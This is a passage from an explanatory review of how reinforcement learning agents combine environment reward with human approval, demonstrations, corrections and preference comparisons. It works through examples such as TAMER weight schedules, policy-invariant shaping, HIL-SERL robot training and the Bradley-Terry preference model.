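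Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a 2 × 2 grid, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and had up to 100 steps to get there. They first gave bad advice, +1 for each move away from the goal. An agent whose method preserves the best policy should learn slowly from such advice but still learn to take the shortest route. Over 50 runs, the corrected method settled on that route, but the original method did not, even when the researchers made the agent explore more.

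They then reversed the advice so that it rewarded moves toward the goal, but the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This happened because the learned values lag behind the changing potential, Φ. Suppose the potential of a good action was −0.2 when the agent last updated the action's value, and has since fallen to −0.5 as more praise came in. The learned value still contains a bonus of 0.2, but the agent now adds −0.5 when it chooses, so the praised action looks 0.3 worse than it should. The penalty disappears once Φ stops changing, but by then the agent needs less help.

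The original method could speed up learning but might change the goal, and correcting it to protect the goal removed the speedup. The researchers' own alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, keeps the advice out of the reward. The advice instead influences the agent's choice of action, and that influence fades over time.

All of this advice came from fixed, consistent rules. Harutyunyan and colleagues left inconsistent advice from real people to future work, noting that such advice would make it harder to show that the potential settles at all. More broadly, Bahrpeyma writes that the established guarantee covers a fixed potential, while in current systems both the learner and the feedback change during training. Researchers still do not know how fast the added reward can change without making learning unstable.

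### Protecting a reward that is wrong

Policy invariance preserves the best behaviour under R even if R is wrong. Suppose G in the corridor is a nursery with a sleeping baby, and R mistakenly gives the agent a reward of 1 for going in. Going in is worth 1 more than staying out, and every potential with Φ(G) = 0 leaves that difference unchanged.

A trainer who gives −1.5 for entering G, and nothing for any other step, lowers the value of entering to −0.5. Staying out is worth 0, so it becomes the best choice. Neither this penalty nor the praise that kept the agent looping instead of finishing is a potential difference. Both change the relative value of two routes from the same starting point.

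Newer methods that accept a wider range of added rewards have the same limit. Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates of the returns from R and from the added reward. It changes the added reward only when that reward would make an action that isn't best under R look best, or make one of the best actions under R look worse. It then adjusts the added reward just enough to restore the order under R.

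Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are very rare, using a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations as the added reward. ADOPS outperformed the plain bonus, which three earlier methods for preserving the best policy had failed to do. They did not test ADOPS with human feedback, and it depends on good estimates of both returns. But if those estimates were accurate in the nursery example, ADOPS would raise the trainer's −1.5 until going in was the best choice again.

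## Setting and fading the weight of human reward

Human approval rarely takes the form of a potential difference, so designers usually limit its influence with the combination weight, β. A schedule for β must specify how strong the human term is at first, whether its strength varies by state, when it fades, and whether it reaches zero.

Whether the weight should fade depends on the purpose of the human reward. If the reward is guidance, its weight can fade to zero once the agent has enough experience of its own, but a correction has to stay. In the nursery version of the corridor, R is 1 for going in and the trainer's reward is −1.5, so going in is worth 1 − 1.5β and staying out is worth 0. The agent stays out only while β is above 2/3. If β starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% after every episode, it falls to 0.66 after eight episodes, which is too low to keep the agent out.

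Most schedules start with a high weight on human reward and lower it over time, but the training of the language model DeepSeek-R1 added preference reward only in its late stages.

### Fading by a fixed factor

In their sequential experiments, where the trainer had finished before reinforcement learning began, Knox and Stone multiplied β by a fixed factor after each episode. With a factor of 0.95, β halves about every 14 episodes. It never reaches zero, but it can become too small to change which action the agent prefers. Their models' predictions mostly lay between −2 and 2, so under action biasing Ĥ can shift the comparison between two actions by at most about 4β. In the original corridor, finishing from B is worth 0.19 more than stepping back. After 60 episodes, β is below about 0.047, too small for any prediction in that range to reverse the choice once the agent has learned those values.

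The starting value of β has no natural scale under action biasing, because β has to make Ĥ comparable to differences in learned value, which vary from task to task. Under control sharing, β is a probability.

This schedule also does not depend on what the trainer is doing. The agent would hardly respond to a trainer who returned after 60 episodes to fix a bad habit.

### A weight that follows the trainer

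To let a trainer step in at any time, Knox and Stone replaced the fixed schedule with what they call an eligibility module. It raises β in situations like those the trainer has recently worked on and lowers it when training stops:

β = c(e·f) / ‖f‖₁

Here f is a list of features describing the current state and action, each scaled between 0 and 1, and ‖f‖₁ is their sum. The list e holds one trace per feature, also between 0 and 1, which records how recently the trainer was training while that feature was active. The constant c is the largest weight the human term can have.

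Suppose a robot vacuum has two features, closeness to the kitchen and closeness to the nursery, and its owner has so far trained it only near the kitchen. The traces are e = (0.9, 0). Near the kitchen, with f = (0.8, 0.2), the weight is

c(0.9 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.72c

Near the nursery, with f = (0.2, 0.8), the weight is only 0.18c. The human-reward model's predictions there are extrapolated from feedback given elsewhere, and the low weight keeps their influence small.

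On each step with training switched on, every trace rises by a fraction a of its feature, up to a maximum of 1. The researchers set a to 0.2, so one more training step near the kitchen changes the traces to (1, 0.04) and the weight to about 0.81c. On each step with training switched off, all traces are multiplied by a decay factor. If that factor is 0.9, ten steps without training multiply the original traces by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the weight near the kitchen falls from 0.72c to about 0.25c.

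A practical decay is much slower. The first version of the module, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011), used a factor of 0.9998, which cut the weight to about a tenth over 100 episodes. For a vacuum that acts five times a second, the same factor would halve the owner's influence roughly every 12 minutes after training stopped. That rate may be reasonable for advice about where crumbs are, but it is far too fast for a rule about the nursery.

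The first version also raised the traces only when feedback arrived, so a trainer who approved but gave no feedback lost influence. In the 2012 version, the trainer starts and stops training with a button, and the traces rise throughout a training period whether or not the trainer gives feedback.

The agent should respond visibly to the trainer, but it should also keep acting on what it has already learned, so that the trainer can praise the good parts and criticize the rest. These aims conflict, so the module compromises by increasing the weight of human reward gradually as training goes on. Knox and Stone also wanted steady behaviour, because a trainer can't easily judge an agent that keeps switching between two policies, as can happen under control sharing.

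### Training during reinforcement learning

The 2011 experiment compared two methods, action biasing and adding Ĥ to the reward, and used the module to set the weight in both. Two of the researchers trained agents on mountain car. Each of the 120 training sessions covered ten episodes of a 500-episode run, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes.

Action biasing beat SARSA alone at all three starting times, both over the whole run and over the last 100 episodes. Adding Ĥ to the reward also helped at first, but within 50 episodes of the end of training, performance collapsed and stayed low for about 100 episodes.

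Knox and colleagues explain the delay by splitting the learned value into two parts, one for the task's reward and one for all the praise still to come. An agent that learns from R + βĤ in effect learns both, because discounted rewards add up. The praise part starts out close to the immediate praise, which is useful advice. As learning continues, it includes praise from further and further ahead, and mountain car has no discounting to limit this. Action biasing uses only the immediate prediction, as if the discount factor for human reward were zero. The explanation fits the timing well, though the researchers did not test discount factors between zero and one.

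The same experiment suggests that the environment reward can make up for a bad model. Some of the trained models, used alone, sent the car into an endless loop from certain starting positions. Agents that combined such a model with R did about as well as agents with better models. Under action biasing, both groups averaged around −100 per episode.

In the 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone tested action biasing and control sharing with the module on mountain car and cart pole. Training began either immediately or after ordinary learning for 20 episodes in mountain car and 25 in cart pole. One of the researchers did all the training, in sessions of about 8 minutes for mountain car and 15 for cart pole. Each run needed its own training session, whereas a recorded model can be reused in any number of sequential experiments. There were therefore only three runs per condition, or 12 per task.

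The sample was too small to show statistical significance, but there was a clear pattern of both methods beating SARSA alone. Even in the least clear case, control sharing on cart pole with late training, the agent earned almost twice as much reward as it did with SARSA alone. Early training gave the best results over a whole run.

The researchers also asked whether a trainer who arrives late should keep the partly trained agent or start again. They compared agents with and without earlier learning over the same number of episodes from the start of training. The agents with earlier learning did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they received fewer episodes of training. Keeping the agent therefore seems better, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

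### A weight that falls in equal steps

Policy invariant explicit shaping, the alternative that Behboudian and colleagues proposed after finding the flaw in dynamic potential-based advice, brings the weight all the way to zero. The agent learns two sets of action values side by side, Q_R from the environment reward and Q_H from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest

Q_R(s, a) + ξQ_H(s, a)

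The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each one, so the advice influences only the first C episodes. The table compares two values of C with a weight that shrinks by a tenth per episode.

| Episode | Fixed factor of 0.9 | C = 5 | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 51 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

Once ξ is zero, the agent acts on Q_R alone and can still find the best policy under R if it keeps exploring enough. Bad advice therefore slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

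The method differs from action biasing because Q_H includes future advice. Behboudian and colleagues consider this more general, since the agent can consider where following the advice leads. Including future advice also brings back the praise loop while ξ is high. For any fixed ξ, an agent that has learned both values accurately for its current policy chooses as if it had learned from R + ξH. In the corridor, with praise of 0.5 for each step toward the goal, looping is worth more than finishing until ξ falls below about 0.54, which takes 24 episodes with C at 50.

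The researchers tested C at 5, 10, 20 and 50 in the 2 × 2 grid. The best value was 50 when the advice pointed toward the goal and 5 when it pointed away. These are the ends of the tested range, so values outside it might have worked better. With the right C, the agent found the shortest route despite bad advice, and good advice sped it up a little. They tested only good advice in the 20 × 20 grid and cart pole, where the gains over SARSA were clearer and the best values of C were 100 and 200.

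These results show how the method performs with a well-chosen C. But the right choice depended on the quality of the advice, which a designer usually doesn't know beforehand. A designer who knew the advice was bad would have no reason to use it.

### Learning the weight from results

One way around this is to let the agent adjust the weight as it learns. Knox and Stone describe an early attempt by Sridharan, who set β so that Ĥ got more weight the more the policy based on it agreed with the policy based on the learned values. This is cautious, but it gives the trainer's feedback the most weight when the agent would have done the same thing without it.

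*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) treats the choice between following the advice and following the agent's own values as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The agent chooses before each episode, and the return from the environment is the payout.

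Standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average payout stays the same, but here one option is an agent that is still learning. Early in training, even mediocre advice can earn more reward than the agent's own choices, so a standard algorithm may keep choosing the advice and give the agent little chance to surpass it.

Their simplest remedy, Lazy PIES, picks each option half the time until the agent's own average return exceeds the average under the advice, then drops the advice for good. This avoids the trap but can be slow. Suppose the advice always earns 60 points, while the agent's own return rises by 2 points each time it acts alone, up to 100. The agent first earns more than 60 on its 31st episode alone, but its low early returns keep its average from passing 60 until the 62nd, after about 124 episodes in total. The rule can also drop good advice after an unlucky start.

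Two more aggressive versions predict each option's future returns, assuming that an option can only improve with use. They drop an option when its best plausible return is below the other's worst. The method treats successive predictions as independent although they come from overlapping data, so it is probably overconfident about when to drop an option. Satsangi and Behboudian report that all three versions benefited from good advice and recovered from bad advice in tests ranging from a simple bandit to the video game Pong.

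A bandit accepts or rejects the advice as a whole. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) instead learns a separate weight z(s, a) for every state and action, so the agent trains on R + z(s, a)F(s, a), where F is the added reward. In an inner loop, the agent improves its policy under this weighted sum. An outer loop adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more R. According to Bahrpeyma, the method could exploit helpful rewards, ignore harmful ones, and turn some unhelpful ones into useful ones.

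*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) gives the outer round more to adjust. One form of its training reward is

f(s, a) + φ₂R(s, a) + φ₃F(s, a)

The algorithm learns both weights, φ₂ and φ₃, and the function f, which can add reward that neither source contains. But nested learning takes a lot of computation, because the outer round has to estimate how a change in the reward will affect a policy the agent hasn't learned yet. Bahrpeyma adds that ordinary variation between training runs can make a weight look better or worse than it is.

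More recent methods adjust the weight more efficiently. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues in which a teacher program changes the weights of several added rewards as a student program becomes more capable. It outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in driving a real vehicle off-road. Another 2025 method, by Ma and colleagues, bases the added reward on estimated success rates. It draws each estimate at random from a range that narrows as data come in, so the added reward encourages exploration early and becomes more consistent later. Neither method learns from a trainer's live approval, so they show only that an automatic schedule can work.

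Most of these methods evaluate the added reward by how much environment reward it brings, so they would discard a correction, as Yu and colleagues' method-picking agent would. A method with separate weights could even give the owner's disapproval a negative weight, turning it into praise. The designer would need another measure of success, such as people's judgments of the finished behaviour, to learn the right weight for a correction.

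### When stored rewards and values go out of date

Changing β also changes the reward the agent is trying to maximize, so some of what it has stored or learned goes out of date. Many deep reinforcement learning agents keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose the vacuum made a turn when R was 0, Ĥ was 1 and β was 1, and stored the sum as a reward of 1. If β has since fallen to 0.2 and Ĥ is still 1, the turn should now earn 0.2, but the agent keeps learning from the stored reward of 1. Stored rewards can also go out of date because Ĥ has changed.

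The agent can fix this by storing the two rewards separately and combining them only when it learns from the step. If it also stores the state and action, it can replace the old prediction of human reward with one from the latest Ĥ.

New rewards do not immediately correct the learned values. In the corridor, an agent trained with β at 1 and praise of 0.5 learns a value of 2.37 for stepping back from B and 1.5 for finishing. If β suddenly drops to 0, finishing is worth 1 and stepping back at most 0.81, but the agent still has the old estimates. If the agent uses Q-learning and always takes the action it values most, it steps back four more times before it finishes with a learning rate of 1, where each update replaces the old estimate completely. With a more typical learning rate of 0.1, it steps back about 50 more times.

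A gradual fade makes the error smaller at any one moment. Keeping separate values for the two rewards, as policy invariant explicit shaping does, reduces it more, because a new weight takes effect at the next choice. Action biasing has the same advantage, since Ĥ never enters the learned values. An agent that uses SARSA may still need some relearning, because its estimates of environment return depend on how it has been behaving.

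Potential-based rewards need extra care. Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 10, every other room has 0, and there is no discounting. The vacuum enters the kitchen while the weight is 1 and gains 10 points. It leaves after the weight has fallen to 0.5 and loses only 5, so it has made a profit from going in and out. Bahrpeyma points out that the weight has to be part of the changing potential:

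γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s)

With this form, the vacuum gradually loses points while it stays in the kitchen, and its total for the visit is again zero. A designer can also avoid the problem by changing the weight only between episodes.

A replay buffer can break this cancellation again. In a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko, the system learns a potential from preferences supplied by an AI model that interprets images and text. The system periodically updates the potential and recalculates the stored rewards. If it updated only the term for the state the agent entered, the terms would no longer cancel. If it updated both terms, every version of the reward would preserve the best policy, but the agent would learn from a series of different rewards. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the published description which the system does, and found that neither would be enough to prove the claimed guarantee.

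## Human reward compared with demonstrations

The owner of a robot vacuum can demonstrate the task by steering it around the flat by remote control, instead of judging what it does. The recording lists each state and the action the owner chose in it. Zhang and colleagues describe behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as two main ways to learn from such a recording.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

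In behavioural cloning, the agent fits a model that predicts the owner's action from the state, then takes the predicted action. This is supervised learning and needs no reward.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a reward that explains why the owner drove that way, and then learns to maximize it. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the reward is a weighted sum of state features, w·φ(s). The return of a policy is then w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. The algorithm searches for weights that give the demonstrated totals a high return.

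Suppose the two features are crumbs collected and time spent in the nursery. The owner's route collects 6 units of crumbs and avoids the nursery, while another route would have collected 8 units of crumbs with 3 units of nursery time. The owner's route is better only if 6w_c > 8w_c + 3w_n, so if crumbs have a weight of 1, the nursery must have a weight below −0.67. The agent could not have learned this from the dirt sensor. But if the nursery route would have collected only 5 units of crumbs, a nursery weight of zero would also explain the owner's choice. A demonstration shows that the environment reward is missing something only when the person gives up some of that reward, whereas pressing the disapproval button at the nursery door can show it even when avoiding the nursery sacrifices no crumbs.

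### How much one signal tells the agent

Suppose an agent has four possible actions in some state, exactly one is correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one as far as the agent knows. A flawless demonstration shows the agent the correct action, which provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information.

If the agent instead tries an action at random and a trainer judges it, the judgment is "right" a quarter of the time, which also identifies the correct action and gives 2 bits of information. The other three quarters of the time it is "wrong", which rules out one action and gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits per judgment. An agent that never repeats a rejected action needs 2.25 judgments on average to identify the right one.

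| Number of actions | Bits from a demonstrated action | Bits from judging a random action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.54 |

The gap grows with the number of actions because a random try is less likely to be right, and each "wrong" rules out a smaller share of the possibilities.

These figures assume that people never make mistakes. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurate people are in practice. Twenty university students with no background in machine learning helped an agent learn mountain car, after the researchers explained the best strategy to them. Ten approved or disapproved of the agent's last action, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next, which is close to giving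 a demonstration one step at a time. Everyone had half a second per step to respond, though they could adjust this.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by the same group, gives the exact figures. The recommended actions were correct 94.9% of the time and the judgments only 48.5%, and this difference is far too large to be chance. Students recommended actions on 47% of steps and gave judgments on 27%, but with so few people that difference could be chance. The researchers called it significant by setting their threshold at p = 0.1146, the p-value of the weakest result they wanted to include.

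The students knew the best strategy, yet their yes-or-no judgments were right only about half the time, which gives the agent almost no information. Bignold and colleagues think the cause was delay. In mountain car, the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so a recommendation that arrives one step late is still correct. A late judgment, however, is applied to a different action from the one the student judged, and an untrained agent chooses its actions more or less at random. The recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation.

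The study is weaker evidence about people's judgment than its numbers make it appear, because the agent assigned each judgment to the step it had just taken, without the delay correction that TAMER uses, and late recommendations did unusually little harm in this task.

### Mistakes in places nobody demonstrated

Behavioural cloning can fail even when the demonstrations are perfect. The agent has examples only from states the person visited, so a small mistake can take it to a state with no example to copy, where it is likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. If a copied policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step of a 100-step task, it spends an average of one step off course when it recovers immediately from every mistake, but about 37 when it never recovers from the first.

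*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, a family of methods called DAgger. The learner acts, a person corrects it in the states it reaches, and the learner trains again with the corrections included.

Human reward has this advantage from the start because the agent is in control and the trainer judges whatever state it reaches. But the trainer has to wait for the agent to do something worth approving. If the vacuum keeps circling under the sofa, an owner who presses the disapproval button gives it no information about the kitchen.

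A demonstrator also has to be able to do the task, while a trainer only has to recognize when it is done well, which is how Deep TAMER's agents could beat their trainers at Bowling. Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011), in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, add that approval buttons work the same way in every task, whereas a demonstrator needs controls made for the particular task, and a robot arm with many joints may be too complicated to control. They also expected demonstrators to have a poorer idea of what the agent had learned, since most demonstration systems don't show the learned policy during teaching.

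They tested some of these expectations in a pilot study. Sixteen undergraduates taught agents cart pole and then mountain car, training some agents with human reward and others with demonstrations in each task. None of the agents used the environment reward. The agents taught by demonstration performed better in both tasks.

The researchers did not test for statistical significance, and the result seems fragile. A simulated coin toss decided which method each student used first, but human reward came first for 14 of 16 students in cart pole and 9 of 13 in mountain car. Among students using a method second, when they already knew the task, the two methods performed almost the same. Partway through, the researchers began telling students to give feedback often. Agents trained with human reward then improved, but so did those trained with demonstrations, for reasons nobody could explain.

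In mountain car, agents that learned from demonstrations performed much worse than the demonstrations, as expected from compounding error. Agents trained with human reward performed about as well after training as during it, so their trainers could judge accurately what they had taught.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people learn a good strategy more easily by controlling the agent than by judging it, which goes against the idea that a trainer only needs to recognize good behaviour. They recommend that trainers first do a new task themselves or watch someone do it well. Deep TAMER's trainers had each played Bowling twice before they trained an agent. Recognizing good play may take some practice, even if it takes less than playing well.

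### Starting human reward from a demonstration

A demonstration can show the agent where to go, and human reward can correct what it does along the way, so it makes sense to start with demonstrations and then use reward. Li, Gomez and colleagues did this with a TAMER agent that plans ahead by simulating possible paths. Such an agent tends to keep returning to states where it has received praise, because it gives them high values, and the trainer never gets to judge what it would do further on.

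In their experiment, a robot had to find its way through a grid of 30 squares to a goal that was next to its starting square but behind a wall, so the shortest route took 19 steps. The trainer first steered the robot to the goal once. Inverse reinforcement learning turned this demonstration into a reward function, which became the robot's initial human-reward model, Ĥ. The trainer then taught the robot with approval and disapproval until it had learned the best route.

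With the demonstration, the agent needed fewer steps and less feedback at all four discount factors tested. At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it learned the best route in three or four episodes instead of five to eight. At 0 and 0.7, it saved only about one episode. The share of feedback that was positive rose from 18–25% to 28–39%, because the agent made fewer mistakes for the trainer to punish.

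The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which agent had received the demonstration, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trainer's habits may also matter. A high discount factor can make an agent loop to collect praise, as in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments, but this trainer mostly punished and left little praise to collect, which may be why far-sighted agents did well here. The students in Bignold and colleagues' study were more typical trainers, and 66% of their judgments were positive.

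### Demonstrations as an added reward

A demonstration can also speed up learning from the environment reward without anyone judging the agent. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, turn it into a potential function, whose discounted differences they add to R. An action has a high potential if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state. They measure the similarity between a state s and a demonstrated state s_d as

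g(s, s_d) = exp(−½(s − s_d)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − s_d))

when the two actions match, and as zero when they don't. The matrix Σ sets how far each example reaches. The potential Φ(s, a) is the highest similarity to any example in the recording.

In cart pole, the researchers scaled each state variable to run from 0 to 1 and used a variance of 0.2. An action has a potential of 1 if the demonstrator took it in exactly the agent's current state. If the nearest demonstrated state with the same action is 0.2 away, the potential is 0.90, at 0.5 it is 0.54, and at 1 it is 0.08. The agent therefore tries demonstrated actions first when near the demonstrated path and explores normally when far from it.

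A poor demonstration can slow the agent's learning but doesn't change which policy is best under R, as long as the agent adds the potential back when it compares learned values. Brys and colleagues also used the potential as the agent's initial estimate of each action's value. These initial estimates have no lasting effect if the agent keeps learning from R.

Experiments in cart pole compared this method with plain reinforcement learning, with copying the demonstrator through a decision tree, and with HAT, an earlier method that uses such a copy to set the agent's initial values. The demonstrator was a well-trained program that made 5% of its moves at random. With a demonstration of 128 steps, the copy was poor, which hurt HAT's performance, but the agent with the added reward learned much faster than one without. It reached nearly the best possible performance with demonstrations orders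 of magnitude shorter than copying needed. With the longest demonstrations, up to 4,096 steps, copying and HAT did better. The decision tree averaged out the demonstrator's random moves, while the potential treats each one as a good example.

The added reward also sped up learning in a version of Super Mario, with a single run by a mediocre program as the demonstration. *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) compared the similarity-based reward with one derived by inverse reinforcement learning and found that the derived reward could cope better with bad demonstrations. A follow-up, *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016), reports that the derived reward beat earlier methods in a maze and in Mario.

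### Demonstrations and corrections on real robots

Recent robot systems often combine several human signals. HIL-SERL, built by Luo, Xu and colleagues, learned 12 separate skills with one or two robot arms, including inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan.

An operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns from these examples to tell the two apart, and the robot gets a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Finally, the robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets into trouble. The learning algorithm stores both the robot's actions and the operator's corrections, and uses the success reward to estimate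 which were worth taking.

Every skill trained with HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate over 100 trials. Most took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt task took six. For most tasks, the researchers also trained a policy to copy the same amount of human data, using a version of DAgger. Across all tasks, the copying methods succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

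Tests on three tasks give an idea of which signal did the work.

| What the robot learned from | Memory card | Car dashboard | Pan flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Copying, with no reward | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success reward was useless alone because the robot never got far enough to earn it. Demonstrations were enough to solve this problem in the pan task, where an operator can't easily step in halfway through a flip. In the dashboard task, even ten times the usual number of demonstrations didn't help, but live corrections did. Copying those corrections without the reward gave a success rate of only 41%, so the robot also needed to practise and learn from the outcome.

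HIL-SERL's success reward comes from a classifier that learns from human judgments. It covers only the end of the task, and the system has almost no other reward to compare it with. If the classifier labeled a half-inserted card as finished, the robot would learn to insert cards halfway. The operators collect extra examples when they notice such errors. They also avoid long interventions that take the robot all the way to success, because these lead the agent to overestimate the value of the states where it needed help.

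HIL-SERL did far worse when another group tried it. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran its public code on a different robot in five tasks, including inserting a plug and routing two cables. It succeeded in at most 16.7% of trials on any task and never on the two hardest. Their own system, ReF-HIL, succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials and took 18 to 63 minutes of training to reach 90%. Training time may explain part of the gap, since HIL-SERL's original runs were mostly longer, and the researchers had presumably tuned their own system more carefully for these tasks. Even so, HIL-SERL's perfect scores from 2024 evidently depend on more than the method itself.

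ReF-HIL also treats a person's decision to intervene as disapproval of the robot's recent actions. When the operator takes over, the algorithm treats up to ten of the preceding actions as mistakes and pushes their estimated value below that of the action a human-trained reference policy would have taken. The robot takes ten actions per second, so this covers up to the last second before the intervention. The operator gives this feedback without being asked for it, and the algorithm, like TAMER, has to infer which actions it applies to. When the researchers removed both this feedback and a component that learns values from successful human runs, success in cable routing fell from 95% to 46.7%. They didn't test removing the feedback alone, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from losing it.

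They also tested penalizing the robot throughout training for departing from the reference policy's actions. After about 70 minutes of training on cable routing, the penalized robot succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 65% for the reference policy and 90% for the robot trained normally. These figures come from one training run each, but they suggest that continued copying can hold back an agent that has started to outperform the policy it copies. The influence of demonstrations may therefore need to fade during training, for the same reason that guidance from human reward does.

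### Saying which way to improve

When an action is a direction or an angle, approval is a particularly weak signal because almost every random choice is wrong. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) instead uses relative corrections, such as "more to the left". The trainer has to know which way to improve the action but doesn't have to supply the right one.

A neural network learns to predict these corrections and then applies them repeatedly. If the robot proposes a heading of 40 degrees and the best one is about 80, two corrections of 20 degrees bring it there. During training, the network adjusts the agent's actions in every second episode but leaves the environment reward unchanged. After a set number of episodes, the agent continues without the network.

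The researchers compared three kinds of signal in a simulated billiards game and in a task where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without collisions. Programs that could already do the tasks supplied all the labels. The table shows roughly how many labels of each kind gave a similar benefit.

| Signal | Billiards | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated actions | 500–1,000 | 50–100 |
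| Relative corrections | 500–1,000 | 350–500 |
| Approval or disapproval | About five times as many as relative corrections | Almost ten times as many as relative corrections |

The number of bits in each response explains only part of this. In billiards, the program rated any shot within 5 degrees of the right one as good. A random shot qualifies 1 time in 36, so a judgment carries about 0.18 bits, while "clockwise" or "counterclockwise" carries about 1, which fits the ratio of five. In navigation, the program rated anything within 20 degrees as good, which raises a judgment to about 0.5 bits, yet the measured gap was wider. Demonstrations probably did so well there because heading straight for the goal usually works, and an agent can learn that from a few examples.

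Schiavi and colleagues then gave the navigation feedback themselves, marking each action as already best or as needing to turn one way or the other. They produced 500 labels in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. If approval labels took as long to give and ten times as many were needed, the same training would have taken more than six hours.

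Relative corrections can also change what the robot aims for. The trained robot passed obstacles on the left and right equally often, since its reward didn't distinguish between them. After about 500 corrections from someone who preferred one side, it used that side 96% of the time, and its success rate stayed about the same (83%, compared with 80% before). Here the robot keeps applying the learned corrections after training. Corrections work less well when the robot needs to behave very differently. In a new building with narrow corridors and doorways, corrections of up to 60 degrees slightly lowered its success rate, and allowing larger ones raised its collision rate from 4% to 21%.

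## Human reward compared with preference comparisons

A preference comparison is easier for a trainer to give than a correction such as "more to the left", because the trainer only has to pick the better of two clips of the agent's behaviour. The agent's designer has to turn these choices into a reward for individual steps before the agent can learn from them by reinforcement learning.

### How choices become a reward

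The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In reinforcement learning, it assumes that every step has a hidden reward r̂(s, a) and that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total. If the totals for two clips are G₁ and G₂, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Suppose the robot vacuum's owner compares a clip of it heading for the kitchen, which totals 2, with a clip of it bumping along a wall, which totals 1. The model gives the owner a 73% chance of choosing the kitchen clip. A difference of 2 would make it 88%, and a difference of 3 would make it 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

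The learning algorithm adjusts r̂ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

loss = −[μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

summed over all comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and if they called the clips equally good, both are ½. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the owner picks the kitchen clip and 1.31 if the owner picks the wall. No single comparison shows which step made a clip better, but over many comparisons r̂ rises for the steps that preferred clips have in common.

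In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an agent from preference comparisons using a loop of three processes. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on r̂, the reward predicted by a reward model. Meanwhile, the system cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The reward model kept training on all the comparisons so far, which changed what the agent learned next.

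The researchers trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. A mistaken answer about an obvious pair then adds at most about 3.0 to the training loss, which would otherwise have no upper limit.

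### Atari games without the score

In the 2017 experiments, agents learned seven Atari games without seeing the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each game and made about 5,500 comparisons, each taking three to five seconds. For reference, the researchers also trained agents on the real score, and on simulated comparisons that always favoured the clip with more points.

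Agents trained on simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched score-trained agents in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched the score-trained agents. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did as well as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the same number of simulated ones. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each game had only one run with human comparisons, so small differences mean little.

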